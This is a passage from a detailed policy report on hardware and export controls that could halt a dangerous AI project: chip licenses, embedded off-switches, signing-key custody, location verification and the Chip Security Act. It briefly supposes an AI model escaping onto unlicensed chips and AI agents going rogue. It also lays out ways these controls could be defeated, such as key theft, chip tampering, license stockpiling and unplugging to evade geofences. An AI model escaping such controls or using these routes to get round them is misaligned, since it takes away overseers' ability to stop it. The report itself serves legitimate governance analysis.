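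ASML may also have a much faster option. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. The report was about a wartime emergency at a friendly company, and ASML has not shown publicly how the shutoff would work. A machine's owner might defeat the shutoff by disconnecting the machine from outside networks, but would then lose remote support. Unlike a lapsed service contract, a remote switch also gives thieves and hostile governments something to attack.

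A switch that worked perfectly on a chipmaking machine could help limit next year's compute, but finished chips would keep running. To stop an AI project within a week, the government would need a comparable control in the AI chips themselves, such as a chip license.

### Stockpiling and other suppliers

A buyer who knows the expiry date can prepare by importing early. If an annual license allows a project to import 120,000 chips and it takes all of them in January, revoking the license in February stops no shipments until the following year. If the license allows only 10,000 a month, the same revocation stops 100,000 chips. Existing rules already let BIS cap quantities, so the main drawback of monthly limits would be less flexibility for the buyer.

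Stockpiling is hard to distinguish from ordinary purchasing. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are raising equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027 even as their future access to Western machines becomes less predictable. They may be stockpiling, but analysts quoted by Reuters also point to competition and enormous demand from AI. Similarly, China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, just before Dutch restrictions fully took hold, but ASML said it was largely filling old orders. A licensing office could ask buyers to report their inventories, which would be more informative than purchase data alone.

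Buyers also look for suppliers who don't need American permission. Bangkokbiznews (2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix have been testing Chinese chipmaking equipment, which costs 20 to 30 percent less than Western equipment, in case Washington tightens its rules on exports and servicing. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites a survey by the US-China Business Council, a trade association, in which 82 percent of companies with delayed licenses said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. These companies want faster licenses, so they have a reason to stress the competition. But if even half of them are right, frequent renewals could gradually destroy the dependence on American suppliers that makes a lapse useful.

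Coordinating with allies would slow this down. In November, members of both parties were trying to add the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill, according to VietnamPlus. The act would press allies such as Japan to adopt matching controls on chipmaking equipment. Its prospects were uncertain, and it would do nothing about Chinese suppliers.

### When the licensing office is the bottleneck

Shorter license terms would give BIS more renewals to process. Suppose 2,000 buyers hold licenses for AI chips. BIS would handle about 500 renewals a year with four-year terms and about 8,100 with 90-day terms. The increase of about 7,600 equals a quarter of all the applications it processed in 2025. Applications took an average of 62 days that year, so a buyer with a 90-day license would have to apply for the next one after 28 days to avoid a gap.

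The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already processes license applications more slowly than it did. It took an average of 38 days per application in fiscal year 2023, when it handled nearly 38,000. In 2025 it handled about 30,500 and took 62 days, according to its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. The bureau points out that this is well within the 90-day legal limit and close to the 60 days of 2024, despite a 43-day government shutdown. This is a fair answer to critics who compare 2025 only with 2023, since most of the slowdown had happened by 2024.

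But the average covers only applications that BIS has processed, so it can look acceptable while the hardest cases remain undecided. Some applications have been pending for one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), though its survey covered only 31 companies, nearly all of which reported delays. For chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, the average was 76 days in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* (2026). Early that year, licensing officers also suspended all processing for a time on instructions from their superiors.

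Renewals depend on a Commerce Department that has lost roughly 20 percent of its staff, according to a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). One current and two former BIS employees told NPR that Kessler personally screens every application for fear of a wrong decision (WXXI News, *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags*, 2026). If they are right, Kessler falling ill in December could stop supplies to every buyer whose license expires at the end of the year. Spreading expiry dates across the calendar and naming a deputy who can sign would remove most of that risk.

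The law could also keep an old license alive while a timely renewal application is pending. American administrative law does this for many licenses, but Congress exempted export licensing. Applying the rule to chips would prevent accidental lapses, but a slow office would then prolong supply to a dangerous project, which short terms are meant to prevent. A better compromise would be a single automatic extension of 30 days, which any of several named officials could cancel. This would give a disrupted office a month to recover and delay a needed cutoff by at most that month.

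## Chips that stop working without a fresh license

A chip license is a small digital file that permits one chip to do a fixed amount of work. A chip would stop or slow down when its license lapsed, whereas a lapsed export license doesn't affect chips already installed. A regulator could therefore halt a project by issuing no more chip licenses. Because each chip checks its own license, this also works for chips that no shutdown signal can reach.

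### From request to shutdown

Offline licensing depends on digital signatures, as a secure shutdown order does. The regulator signs each license with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key. Nobody can make signatures with the public key, so every chip can carry a copy.

The researcher James Petrie has published the most detailed simple version. In the design by Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, a license passes through six steps:

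1. Each chip has a unique device ID, which its owner can read but can't easily change.
2. The owner sends the regulator the IDs of its chips, by email or through a website, perhaps with their purpose and location.
3. If the regulator approves, it writes a license for each chip and signs it with the private key. The license contains the device ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, which are the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The chipmaker can deliver the file.
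4. When the chip starts, it looks for an unused license in its memory. It accepts one only if the signature is genuine, the device ID is its own, the license number is higher than any it has used before, and the allowance is a sensible number.
5. The chip records the license number as used and counts down the allowance as its clock ticks.
6. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it refuses to compute.

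Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under a week.

Each check blocks a simple kind of cheating. The device ID keeps an owner from using one license on many chips, and the license number keeps the owner from reusing a license. The signature prevents forgery, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) identifies as a key risk for this kind of scheme.

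*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory as other possible units for the allowance. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. The paper also cites a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock certain features of their chips. Intel's customers want the features they are paying for, though, whereas an AI project facing a cutoff would have a strong incentive to defeat the license.

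### A firmware update for existing chips

Petrie's 2024 design needs no new hardware if a chip already has three security features. Firmware verification lets the chip start only if the manufacturer has signed its firmware, so the owner can't install a version without the license check. Rollback protection stops the owner from going back to an older signed version that predates the check. Secure non-volatile memory keeps its contents when the power is off and is hard for the owner to rewrite, so the chip can store a record of the licenses it has used.

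Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center chip, appears to have all three. Petrie inferred this from a product brief mentioning firmware authentication and rollback protection, since rollback protection requires secure memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of published research, adds that the H100 already counts its operations and tracks its memory use and power consumption. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak protection against an owner trying to cheat.

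There is less public evidence about other chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says that leading chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the features that controls of this kind need. Nvidia's newer data center chips probably have the same three features as the H100, because customers rely on them to protect their own data.

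Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, and that chips could be using the firmware within a year. He called the development times rough because he had no access to the chips' internal designs. He compared the firmware to the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which were probably harder to build because the chip had to detect what kind of work it was doing.

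Two years later, in April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as needing research and development, with no working prototypes. Ansari notes that the 2024 paper that proposed periodic chip licenses itself called hardware-based remote enforcement "unproven." These findings are compatible with Petrie's estimate, which was for a manufacturer that wanted to do the work. Ansari relied on published sources, so a chipmaker could have an undisclosed prototype.

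Petrie admits that firmware can't protect a chip from somebody who physically alters it, although he thinks such tampering would be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. He also notes that if the manufacturer signs a flawed release, attackers could exploit the flaw indefinitely on chips that haven't been updated past that release. He couldn't determine how much spare secure memory the H100 has.

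The memory limit also affects how quickly a cutoff could take effect. The chip would record each used license by permanently changing at least one bit, and Petrie guessed that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. Over a working life of five years, a chip with 100 bits could accept one license every 18 days, and a chip with 30 bits one every 61 days. Restarts would make this worse, because a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current license. Weekly licenses would require about 260 bits per chip.

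Petrie proposes a way around the limit. Each time the chip starts, it could generate a random number, and the regulator would sign that number as part of the license. An old license would never match the new number, so the chip wouldn't need to remember which licenses it had used. But the chip couldn't restart until the regulator, or an automated server, had sent a new license.

Chip owners also have to install the firmware update. Governments could require this, or chipmakers could make it a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. Nvidia used similar leverage in November 2026, when it told partners to join its Fleet Intelligence tracking system or lose their official status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*. Large companies own most AI chips, and they would probably comply if they wanted next year's chips. A secret project that already had all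 the chips it needed would not install the update. Regulators could at least identify the owners who had complied, because a chip can produce a signed report of its firmware version.

### Building the switch into the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a stronger version for future chips. Thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, would sit among the chip's ordinary ones. Each block would do a small but necessary job, such as adding numbers or directing data, and would stop doing it without a valid license. Defeating a firmware check unlocks the whole chip, whereas an attacker facing this design would have to bypass the license checks in most of the blocks and keep those blocks working.

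Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion.

Each block starts with an allowance of zero whenever the chip powers up. It then generates a random number and waits for a license signed for that number. A power failure would therefore stop every chip at a site until new licenses arrived, which would be a serious nuisance after a storm. Officials could also use this to speed up a cutoff, because once they had stopped issuing licenses, a momentary power interruption would end the project's computing at once. The interruption would have to happen at the tenant's own switch, where backup power couldn't prevent it.

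Nobody has built such a chip. Petrie acknowledges that hardware takes years to design and that chip designers would have to cooperate. A flaw in the blocks could also stop lawful users from using their chips. A smaller problem is that each chip would have to send out roughly 10 kilobytes of random-looking data for every renewal. For 100,000 chips that is about a gigabyte, and a company that keeps its data center off the internet might worry that stolen information was hidden in it.

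A buyer would also want proof that the blocks only check licenses, and a regulator would want proof that the manufacturer had included them. Petrie suggests auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture, so a regulator should probably budget for several.

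### How long the chips would keep running

How quickly a chip license stops a project depends on how long each license lasts and how early the owner renews it. Let a license last T days, and suppose the owner replaces it with a new one when m days remain. If the expiry dates are spread evenly across the project's chips, each chip has between m and T days left at any moment. When the regulator stops renewing:

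first chip stops after m days

last chip stops after T days

average running time = (T + m) ÷ 2

If chips run on 30-day licenses that are renewed a week before they expire, and renewals stop, every chip keeps working for the first 7 days, all have stopped by day 30, and the average chip runs for 18.5 days.

The early renewal protects users, because no chip stops for m days if the regulator's license servers fail or are attacked. But a project that officials want to stop gets the same m days. No choice of dates can protect users from an outage without delaying a deliberate cutoff by as long, because in both cases the chip receives no license.

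The rest of the license period is easier to shorten. An eight-day license renewed daily always has at least seven days left, so it protects users from a week's outage as well as the 30-day license does. Once renewals end, it stops the average chip 11 days sooner.

| License length (T) | Days left at renewal (m) | First chip stops | Average chip stops | Last chip stops | Renewals per chip per year |
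|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 14 | Day 14 | Day 52 | Day 90 | About 5 |
| 30 days | 7 | Day 7 | Day 18.5 | Day 30 | About 16 |
| 8 days | 7 | Day 7 | Day 7.5 | Day 8 | 365 |
| 3 days | 2 | Day 2 | Day 2.5 | Day 3 | 365 |

Daily renewal is a disadvantage when an outage outlasts the reserve. After ten days without a license server, about 13 percent of chips with 30-day licenses would have stopped, compared with all the chips with eight-day licenses. The regulator needs a backup way to deliver licenses, and Petrie suggests satellite links or storage devices carried by hand. Daily renewal may also need more secure memory than an H100 has. Petrie estimates that 2,000 bits would cover daily licenses for five years, which a new chip could easily include.

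Software would have to handle the renewals, because a 30-day chip license would expire long before the Bureau of Industry and Security finished an average export application. But automatic renewal would remove the main advantage of a reversed default, which is that supply stops when officials fail to act. One solution is to make the signing software depend on an official's monthly approval, while letting any of several named officials remove a project from the list at any time. With eight-day licenses, a deliberate cutoff would stop the average chip in 7.5 days. If officials couldn't agree and let the approval lapse, the average chip would stop in about 22 days, because the approval would have half a month left on average.

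These figures assume that a new license replaces the old one. In the 2024 firmware design, the chip can store the next license and start it when the current one runs out, so each chip has between m and T + m days left. For the 30-day license, the average time left rises from 18.5 to 22 days. An owner could also stockpile licenses for use after a cutoff. Petrie proposes making owners prove they have used their old licenses before they get more.

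A license that limits work rather than time creates another loophole. A project with 100,000 chips and an average of 18.5 days of work left on each has 1.85 million chip-days left. If it could switch chips off and save their remaining allowance, it could run 1,000 at a time for about five years. Petrie's design partly prevents this, because a chip that loses power forfeits its current license, but licenses it hasn't started would remain valid. An expiry date would close the loophole, but the chip would need a clock that its owner can't set back. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, puts both a work budget and an expiry date in the license.

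### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Ansari describes a RAND proposal that would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping it completely. Its owner could still save files and shut the system down in an orderly way, and a mistaken cutoff would do less damage. But 100,000 chips at 1 percent have the combined computing power of 1,000 chips at full speed, which could be enough to run a large model, although slowly. The slowdown would therefore stop a big training run far more reliably than it would prevent the use of a finished model.

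*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton study, examines the milder option of slowing a chip down. The engineers simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data center chip, and restricted its access to its on-chip memory. Cutting one memory resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80 percent on typical AI calculations. Shrinking a shared memory store mainly slowed the reading of a prompt, and making that store slower to respond mainly slowed the writing of an answer. The simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or about 50 millionths of a second.

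Ma and Forzani argue that a full shutdown harms unrelated work and suits only threats that are certain and severe. An 80 percent slowdown would be a sensible intermediate step when officials have alarming but inconclusive evidence. But it would leave a 100,000-chip project with the equivalent of 20,000 chips, so the regulator should be able to follow it with a full stop. The results come from simulation, and Ma and Forzani don't specify who would order the slowdown or on what evidence.

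### When licensed chips would be most of the stock

A firmware update could cover some chips already in use, while embedded blocks could only go into new ones. O'Gara and colleagues consider retrofitting especially valuable because each year of delay leaves more chips in use without controls. Regulators could also use firmware to test the paperwork and servers, since a later hardware version could use the same licenses. CNAS recommends starting with firmware on chips exported to places where smuggling is likely, then adding packaging that reveals tampering, and then hardening later generations of chips.

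Growth in the stock gives a rough timetable. Petrie's 2025 paper cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. Suppose that continues, no old chips retire, and every new chip needs a license from some starting date. After t months:

licensed share = 1 − 2^(−t ÷ 10)

The share reaches half after 10 months and 90 percent after 33 months. Developing the mechanism would take additional time, which CNAS estimated at 18 months to four years for properly secured hardware.

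| Approach | Development | Half of installed compute | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on new chips and half the old ones | 12 months | 12 months | 35 months |
| Firmware on new chips only | 12 months | 22 months | 45 months |
| Secured hardware, fast development | 18 months | 28 months | 51 months |
| Secured hardware, slow development | 48 months | 58 months | 81 months |

The months count from when manufacturers start serious work. If they had all started in December 2026, secured hardware would reach half the stock between April 2029 and October 2031. A slower market or exemptions would delay this. If only half of new chips needed a license, the licensed share would approach half but never reach it. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware controls would take four years after development to spread widely enough. At the assumed growth rate, secured hardware would make up 96 percent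 of the stock after four years.

A falling share of unlicensed chips can mislead, though, because those chips would still exist. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that controls need only cover new compute, because the uncontrolled fraction then shrinks. That is a good argument for the largest training runs, which need the newest chips in great numbers, but a much weaker one for an escaped model that can run on a thousand chips. If there were ten million unlicensed chips when the rule began, that model would need one in ten thousand of them, however many licensed chips came later.

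### Guarding the signing key

Whoever holds the regulator's private key controls the scheme. A thief with the key could sign unlimited licenses, which would make a cutoff useless. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, no chip could get another license, and in Petrie's embedded design all of them would become permanently unusable. Making more copies protects against destruction but gives thieves more targets.

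The usual remedy is to divide the signing power among several custodians and require some of them to act together. If any k of n custodians can sign:

custodians a thief must compromise = k

custodians a saboteur must disable = n − k + 1

If any three of five custodians can sign a license, a thief would have to compromise three of them to forge one, and a saboteur would have to disable three to block one. If each custodian independently had a 5 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of three or more being compromised would be about 0.1 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single key. Requiring all five signatures would protect better against theft, but a saboteur would then need to disable only one custodian. The custodians shouldn't all use the same equipment or software, because one flaw could then compromise all of them. They could be different agencies or even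 different governments.

Daily renewals make the license-signing key easier to steal because a server needs constant access to it. A regulator could keep a master key offline and use it once a month to approve a temporary signing key. If the chips can tell the date, anyone who stole the temporary key could issue licenses only until the month ended.

Firmware is easier to fix after someone steals a signing key, because the manufacturer can release an update with a new public key, and rollback protection prevents a return to the old one. Petrie's embedded blocks have the public key built permanently into the circuit, which prevents tampering but also prevents anyone from replacing the key. He suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. If two million chips came in 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 of them.

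The firmware design has a second critical key, which the chipmaker uses to sign firmware. Someone who obtained this key could sign a version without the license check, and the chips would accept it as genuine. Chipmakers have to protect their signing keys even without licensing.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded in a blog post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

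Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's chips contain any of these and argues that they never should. Nvidia calls built-in shutdown controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors," because one weakness could disable every chip that has them. Its processors run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. It also points to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in access for officials that the US government introduced in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia says that the existence of built-in access was enough to undermine users' confidence.

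Nvidia's argument is strongest against a switch that somebody can operate remotely and in secret. With offline licensing, the chip receives no shutdown command, and its owner knows about the license and handles it. A hacker who took over the license servers could refuse renewals, but the regulator would have m days to regain control before any chip stopped. The danger would be much greater if licenses were very short or the attack lasted for weeks.

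CNAS answers the other points in two reports. It would apply the controls mainly to specialized data center chips, which would spare most scanners and radar sets but not hospitals that rent data center computing. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) accepts that the Clipper chip was badly designed and contrasts it with the security module in Apple's iPhones, which blocks unauthorized software while protecting the owner's privacy. The comparison only partly supports CNAS's case, since Apple's module mostly serves the phone's owner. CNAS also concedes that existing commercial mechanisms would need much stronger protection against well-resourced attackers.

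Nvidia rejects a similar comparison with the "find my phone" feature because phone owners choose to use it. Owner control is reasonable for ordinary security, but it can't work for a cutoff, because the owner may be the one officials want to stop. Nvidia has since offered its own shutdown tool for AI agents. Its Sentry platform can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of the agent crossing a security boundary, according to *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* (Lacsina, 2026). This is consistent with Nvidia's 2025 position if the customer controls the tool, which seems likely.

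The loss of trust abroad is harder to answer. China summoned Nvidia over an allegation that was unproven. Sharma, in *'Kill switch'*, found no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling chips over an export violation, but he reports growing concern about technological sovereignty. Ansari considers the political objection more serious than the technical ones, because many governments won't accept another country being able to disable their computers.

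Petrie and CNAS both suggest compensating chipmakers by letting them sell in markets that export controls would otherwise close. Buyers who can't get American chips might well accept ones that need a license to keep working. But a buyer in Germany or Japan who can already get chips without that requirement would get a worse product, and might turn to a supplier that doesn't impose it. A government that wanted licenses on most of the world's AI chips would probably have to require them from all the major manufacturers at the same time.

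## Limiting where and how chips can be used

Chip licenses would make every buyer depend on a regulator for permission to use their chips. A milder control is location verification, in which a chip proves roughly where it is so that officials can learn if it has been smuggled. Another is for manufacturers to limit how many chips can work together on one training run. Congress may soon require location verification, or a substitute such as inspections, for AI chips sold abroad.

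### Timing a reply from the chip

The usual technical way to verify a chip's location is to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key stored inside the chip and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and using a new number each time prevents old answers from being reused, as it does for chip licenses.

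The server then works out how far away the chip could possibly be. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the measured time includes the trip in both directions:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip's reply over fiber takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China, because the nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal arrive sooner. Radio and satellite links are faster than fiber, at almost 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use that speed and set the limit at 1,500 kilometers, which still excludes Hainan.

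Indirect cable routes and network delays make the circle larger than necessary. Suppose a chip is 500 kilometers from the server, the cable takes a route one and a half times as long, and equipment along the way adds 2 milliseconds. The reply takes 9.5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 950 kilometers. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes most of the random delay from busy networks, but not the delay from the indirect route. Using servers in several places narrows the area, because the chip must lie inside all their circles.

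The chip also takes time to compute its signature. If that takes 3 milliseconds, a 10-millisecond reply leaves 7 for travel, and the distance shrinks to 700 kilometers. The regulator should deduct only the shortest time the chip could need, because otherwise an owner who sped up the signing would make the chip appear closer than it is.

This precision is good enough in Singapore but poor near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometers from China, so a server there would need to receive a chip's reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China, and delays from ordinary network equipment could use up much of that time. Timing also can't identify the chip's user or the building it is in, which officials would need to know before sending an inspector or cutting the power. A chip in the location its export license requires may still be working for a banned project that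 rents it over the internet.

A smuggler could get around the test by extracting a chip's private key and installing it in a computer near the server, but that means physically attacking each chip. Not answering the test is far easier, so in practice honest owners' chips would answer and investigators would look for the rest. A missing chip would go unnoticed for half a day on average if the test were run daily, and for six months if chips were inspected once a year.

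### What Nvidia already runs

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that some of his company's chips had reached China illegally. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). If so, checking the first buyer's papers won't reveal much smuggling, and it makes more sense to track the chips themselves.

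Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software does this. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data center chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Shortly before the hearing, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software verifies each product's identity and location for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

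This is probably the best evidence that location reporting works on real chips at scale. It is weaker evidence about smuggling, because the enrolled chips belong to customers who agreed to install the software, and there are less than a quarter as many of them as the estimated number of smuggled chips. The count also doesn't show how precisely Nvidia can locate the chips or whether a hostile owner could fool the system. Independent engineers should try to fool it, with Nvidia's permission, before any government relies on it.

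Nvidia's remedy is limited too. TechRadar reports that the company hasn't disclosed penalties for breaking the new rules, but its treatment of Megaspeed, the suspected smuggler, suggests it would stop selling to violators. Huang told the senators that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. A sales ban leaves installed chips running.

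A regulator that used Nvidia's software would also be relying on the seller to report its own customers. After Nvidia's general counsel testified in the House, Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, compared the company's controls to those of a video game chip maker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, also wants the government involved, and told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The simplest improvement would be for BIS, or a contractor it chooses, to run the servers and receive the replies directly.

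### Reporting a chip or switching it off

Chips that report their location make violations faster to detect. Geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area, also makes the cutoff itself faster because nobody has to reach the building. But when the location record is wrong or missing, geofencing does far more damage than location reporting alone.

A company might lawfully ship 1,000 chips from Singapore to a new data center in Japan but forget to tell the regulator. If the chips only report their location, an official would see them in an unexpected country, call the company and get the paperwork. If they are geofenced, they would stop working on arrival and stay off until someone updated the approved area. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the company would lose $60,000 a day. If the update took 62 days, the average time BIS needed for a license application in 2025, the loss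 would be about $3.7 million.

A failed connection is harder to handle. Suppose a site with 50,000 chips loses its outside link for six hours. If the chips are only required to report, they all stop reporting at once, which looks like an outage, and one phone call would probably settle it. If they shut down whenever they can't reach the server, the outage costs $750,000 in lost rent and interrupts whatever they were doing. But if they keep running without a connection, a smuggler can avoid the shutdown by unplugging the network cable.

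One compromise is a grace period. Chips that could run for three days without contact would keep working through nearly all outages, but a smuggler would also get three days of computing. A geofence with a grace period is almost the same as a chip license that the regulator renews only after the chip proves where it is. Building the geofence into the license system would be better than adding a second switch, because that system already has a reserve for outages and a list of officials who can act.

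It makes sense to require location reporting first, because a person checks the facts before anything is cut off. But reporting helps least where a cutoff is hardest to enforce. If a chip turns up in Malaysia, the government there may be willing to send an inspector, whereas if it turns up in Shenzhen, American officials would know where it is but could only block future sales to whoever supplied it.

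### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of verification a condition of exporting AI chips, but its sponsors have weakened it as it moved through Congress. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the 2025 Senate text would have required companies to add location verification to chips before exporting them, starting within 180 days of enactment. Export license holders would also have had to promptly report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

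In August 2025 Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, drafted a version for that year's defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) kept both duties but allowed a year to meet them. It also defined the acceptable methods broadly, including timed replies, regular inspections, and written certifications by American companies that kept control of their chips.

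The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42–0 in March 2026. It replaced location verification with a check on whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern," meaning countries under an American arms embargo and any others the Commerce secretary adds. The change makes sense if the only aim is to keep chips out of China, but it would make dangerous projects harder to find, because nobody would have to notice chips that had moved from Singapore to an unlisted site in a third country.

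Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated June 28, added another step, in which Commerce would first assess possible methods, their costs and their feasibility, and report to Congress within 210 days. The requirement would still take effect within a year, but only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in that report, so the secretary could limit it by recommending little.

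| Version | Deadline for the requirement | What the mechanism must verify | Reporting to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate text, 2025 | 180 days | The chip's location, before export | Exporters must report wrong locations, wrong users and tampering |
| House draft, August 2025 | One year | The chip's location, before export | The same |
| Committee text, March 2026 | One year | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | The final rule must require reports when a check fails |
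| House amendment, June 2026 | One year, after an assessment | The same, within the limits of the assessment | The final rule may require such reports |

The last column matters most for detection. Under the June wording, Commerce could require a mechanism on every exported chip without ever requiring reports of failed checks. If it did require reports, it would first have to allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. That makes sense for the failed connection described above, but the rule should set a specific time limit, since a smuggler can always claim that the equipment is being repaired.

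These measures would not switch a chip off. Both of Huizenga's versions say that nothing in them directs the secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." That wording doesn't forbid such mechanisms, and the 2026 version preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, so a future secretary might try to require one under general export-control law. The 2026 version exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not help find an American project. It also requires no physical changes to hardware, so manufacturers would have to meet it with software, firmware or inspections.

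If the June version became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce's report would be due in late July 2027, its proposed rule in late September and the final rule by the end of December. Stronger mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030, if at all, because the assessment of them would be due two years after enactment and Commerce could then take up to two more years to require them. Rehman (2026) makes this point about the March text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and considers the deadlines far too long. Rehman claims no legal expertise but reads the dates correctly.

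The one-year wait also leaves out many chips. If installed computing power keeps doubling every ten months, chips sold during 2027 would provide about 56 percent of it at the end of that year. The rule would apply to exported chips in that group only when someone re-exported or transferred them.

Rehman also objects that the inspections only have to be "periodic," so a site could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for this reason. Commerce could fix this in the rule without going back to Congress. It could also require the record of every exported chip's location and user, which is now optional, as Rehman rightly wants. Officials would need that record, along with one for domestic chips, for a shutdown order.

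### Whether Congress will pass it

The act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, unnamed sources said the Senate's version would include the act and two related bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). By November, that version included all three, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). The related bills are the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip sales.

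The political case became much stronger in November, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries backed adding chip restrictions to the final bill, Lau and colleagues report. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

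The White House hadn't endorsed the package when The Korea Times reported on it in November. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace he thinks President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill, because Trump wants the military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, puts the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65 percent. He wants the measures to pass, and the ones that do might not include this one.

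In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was still not law, and its sponsors were waiting to see whether the final defense bill would include it. There is reason for caution because the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, was dropped from the final text of last year's defense bill after Huang met Trump, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

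### Objections and who profits

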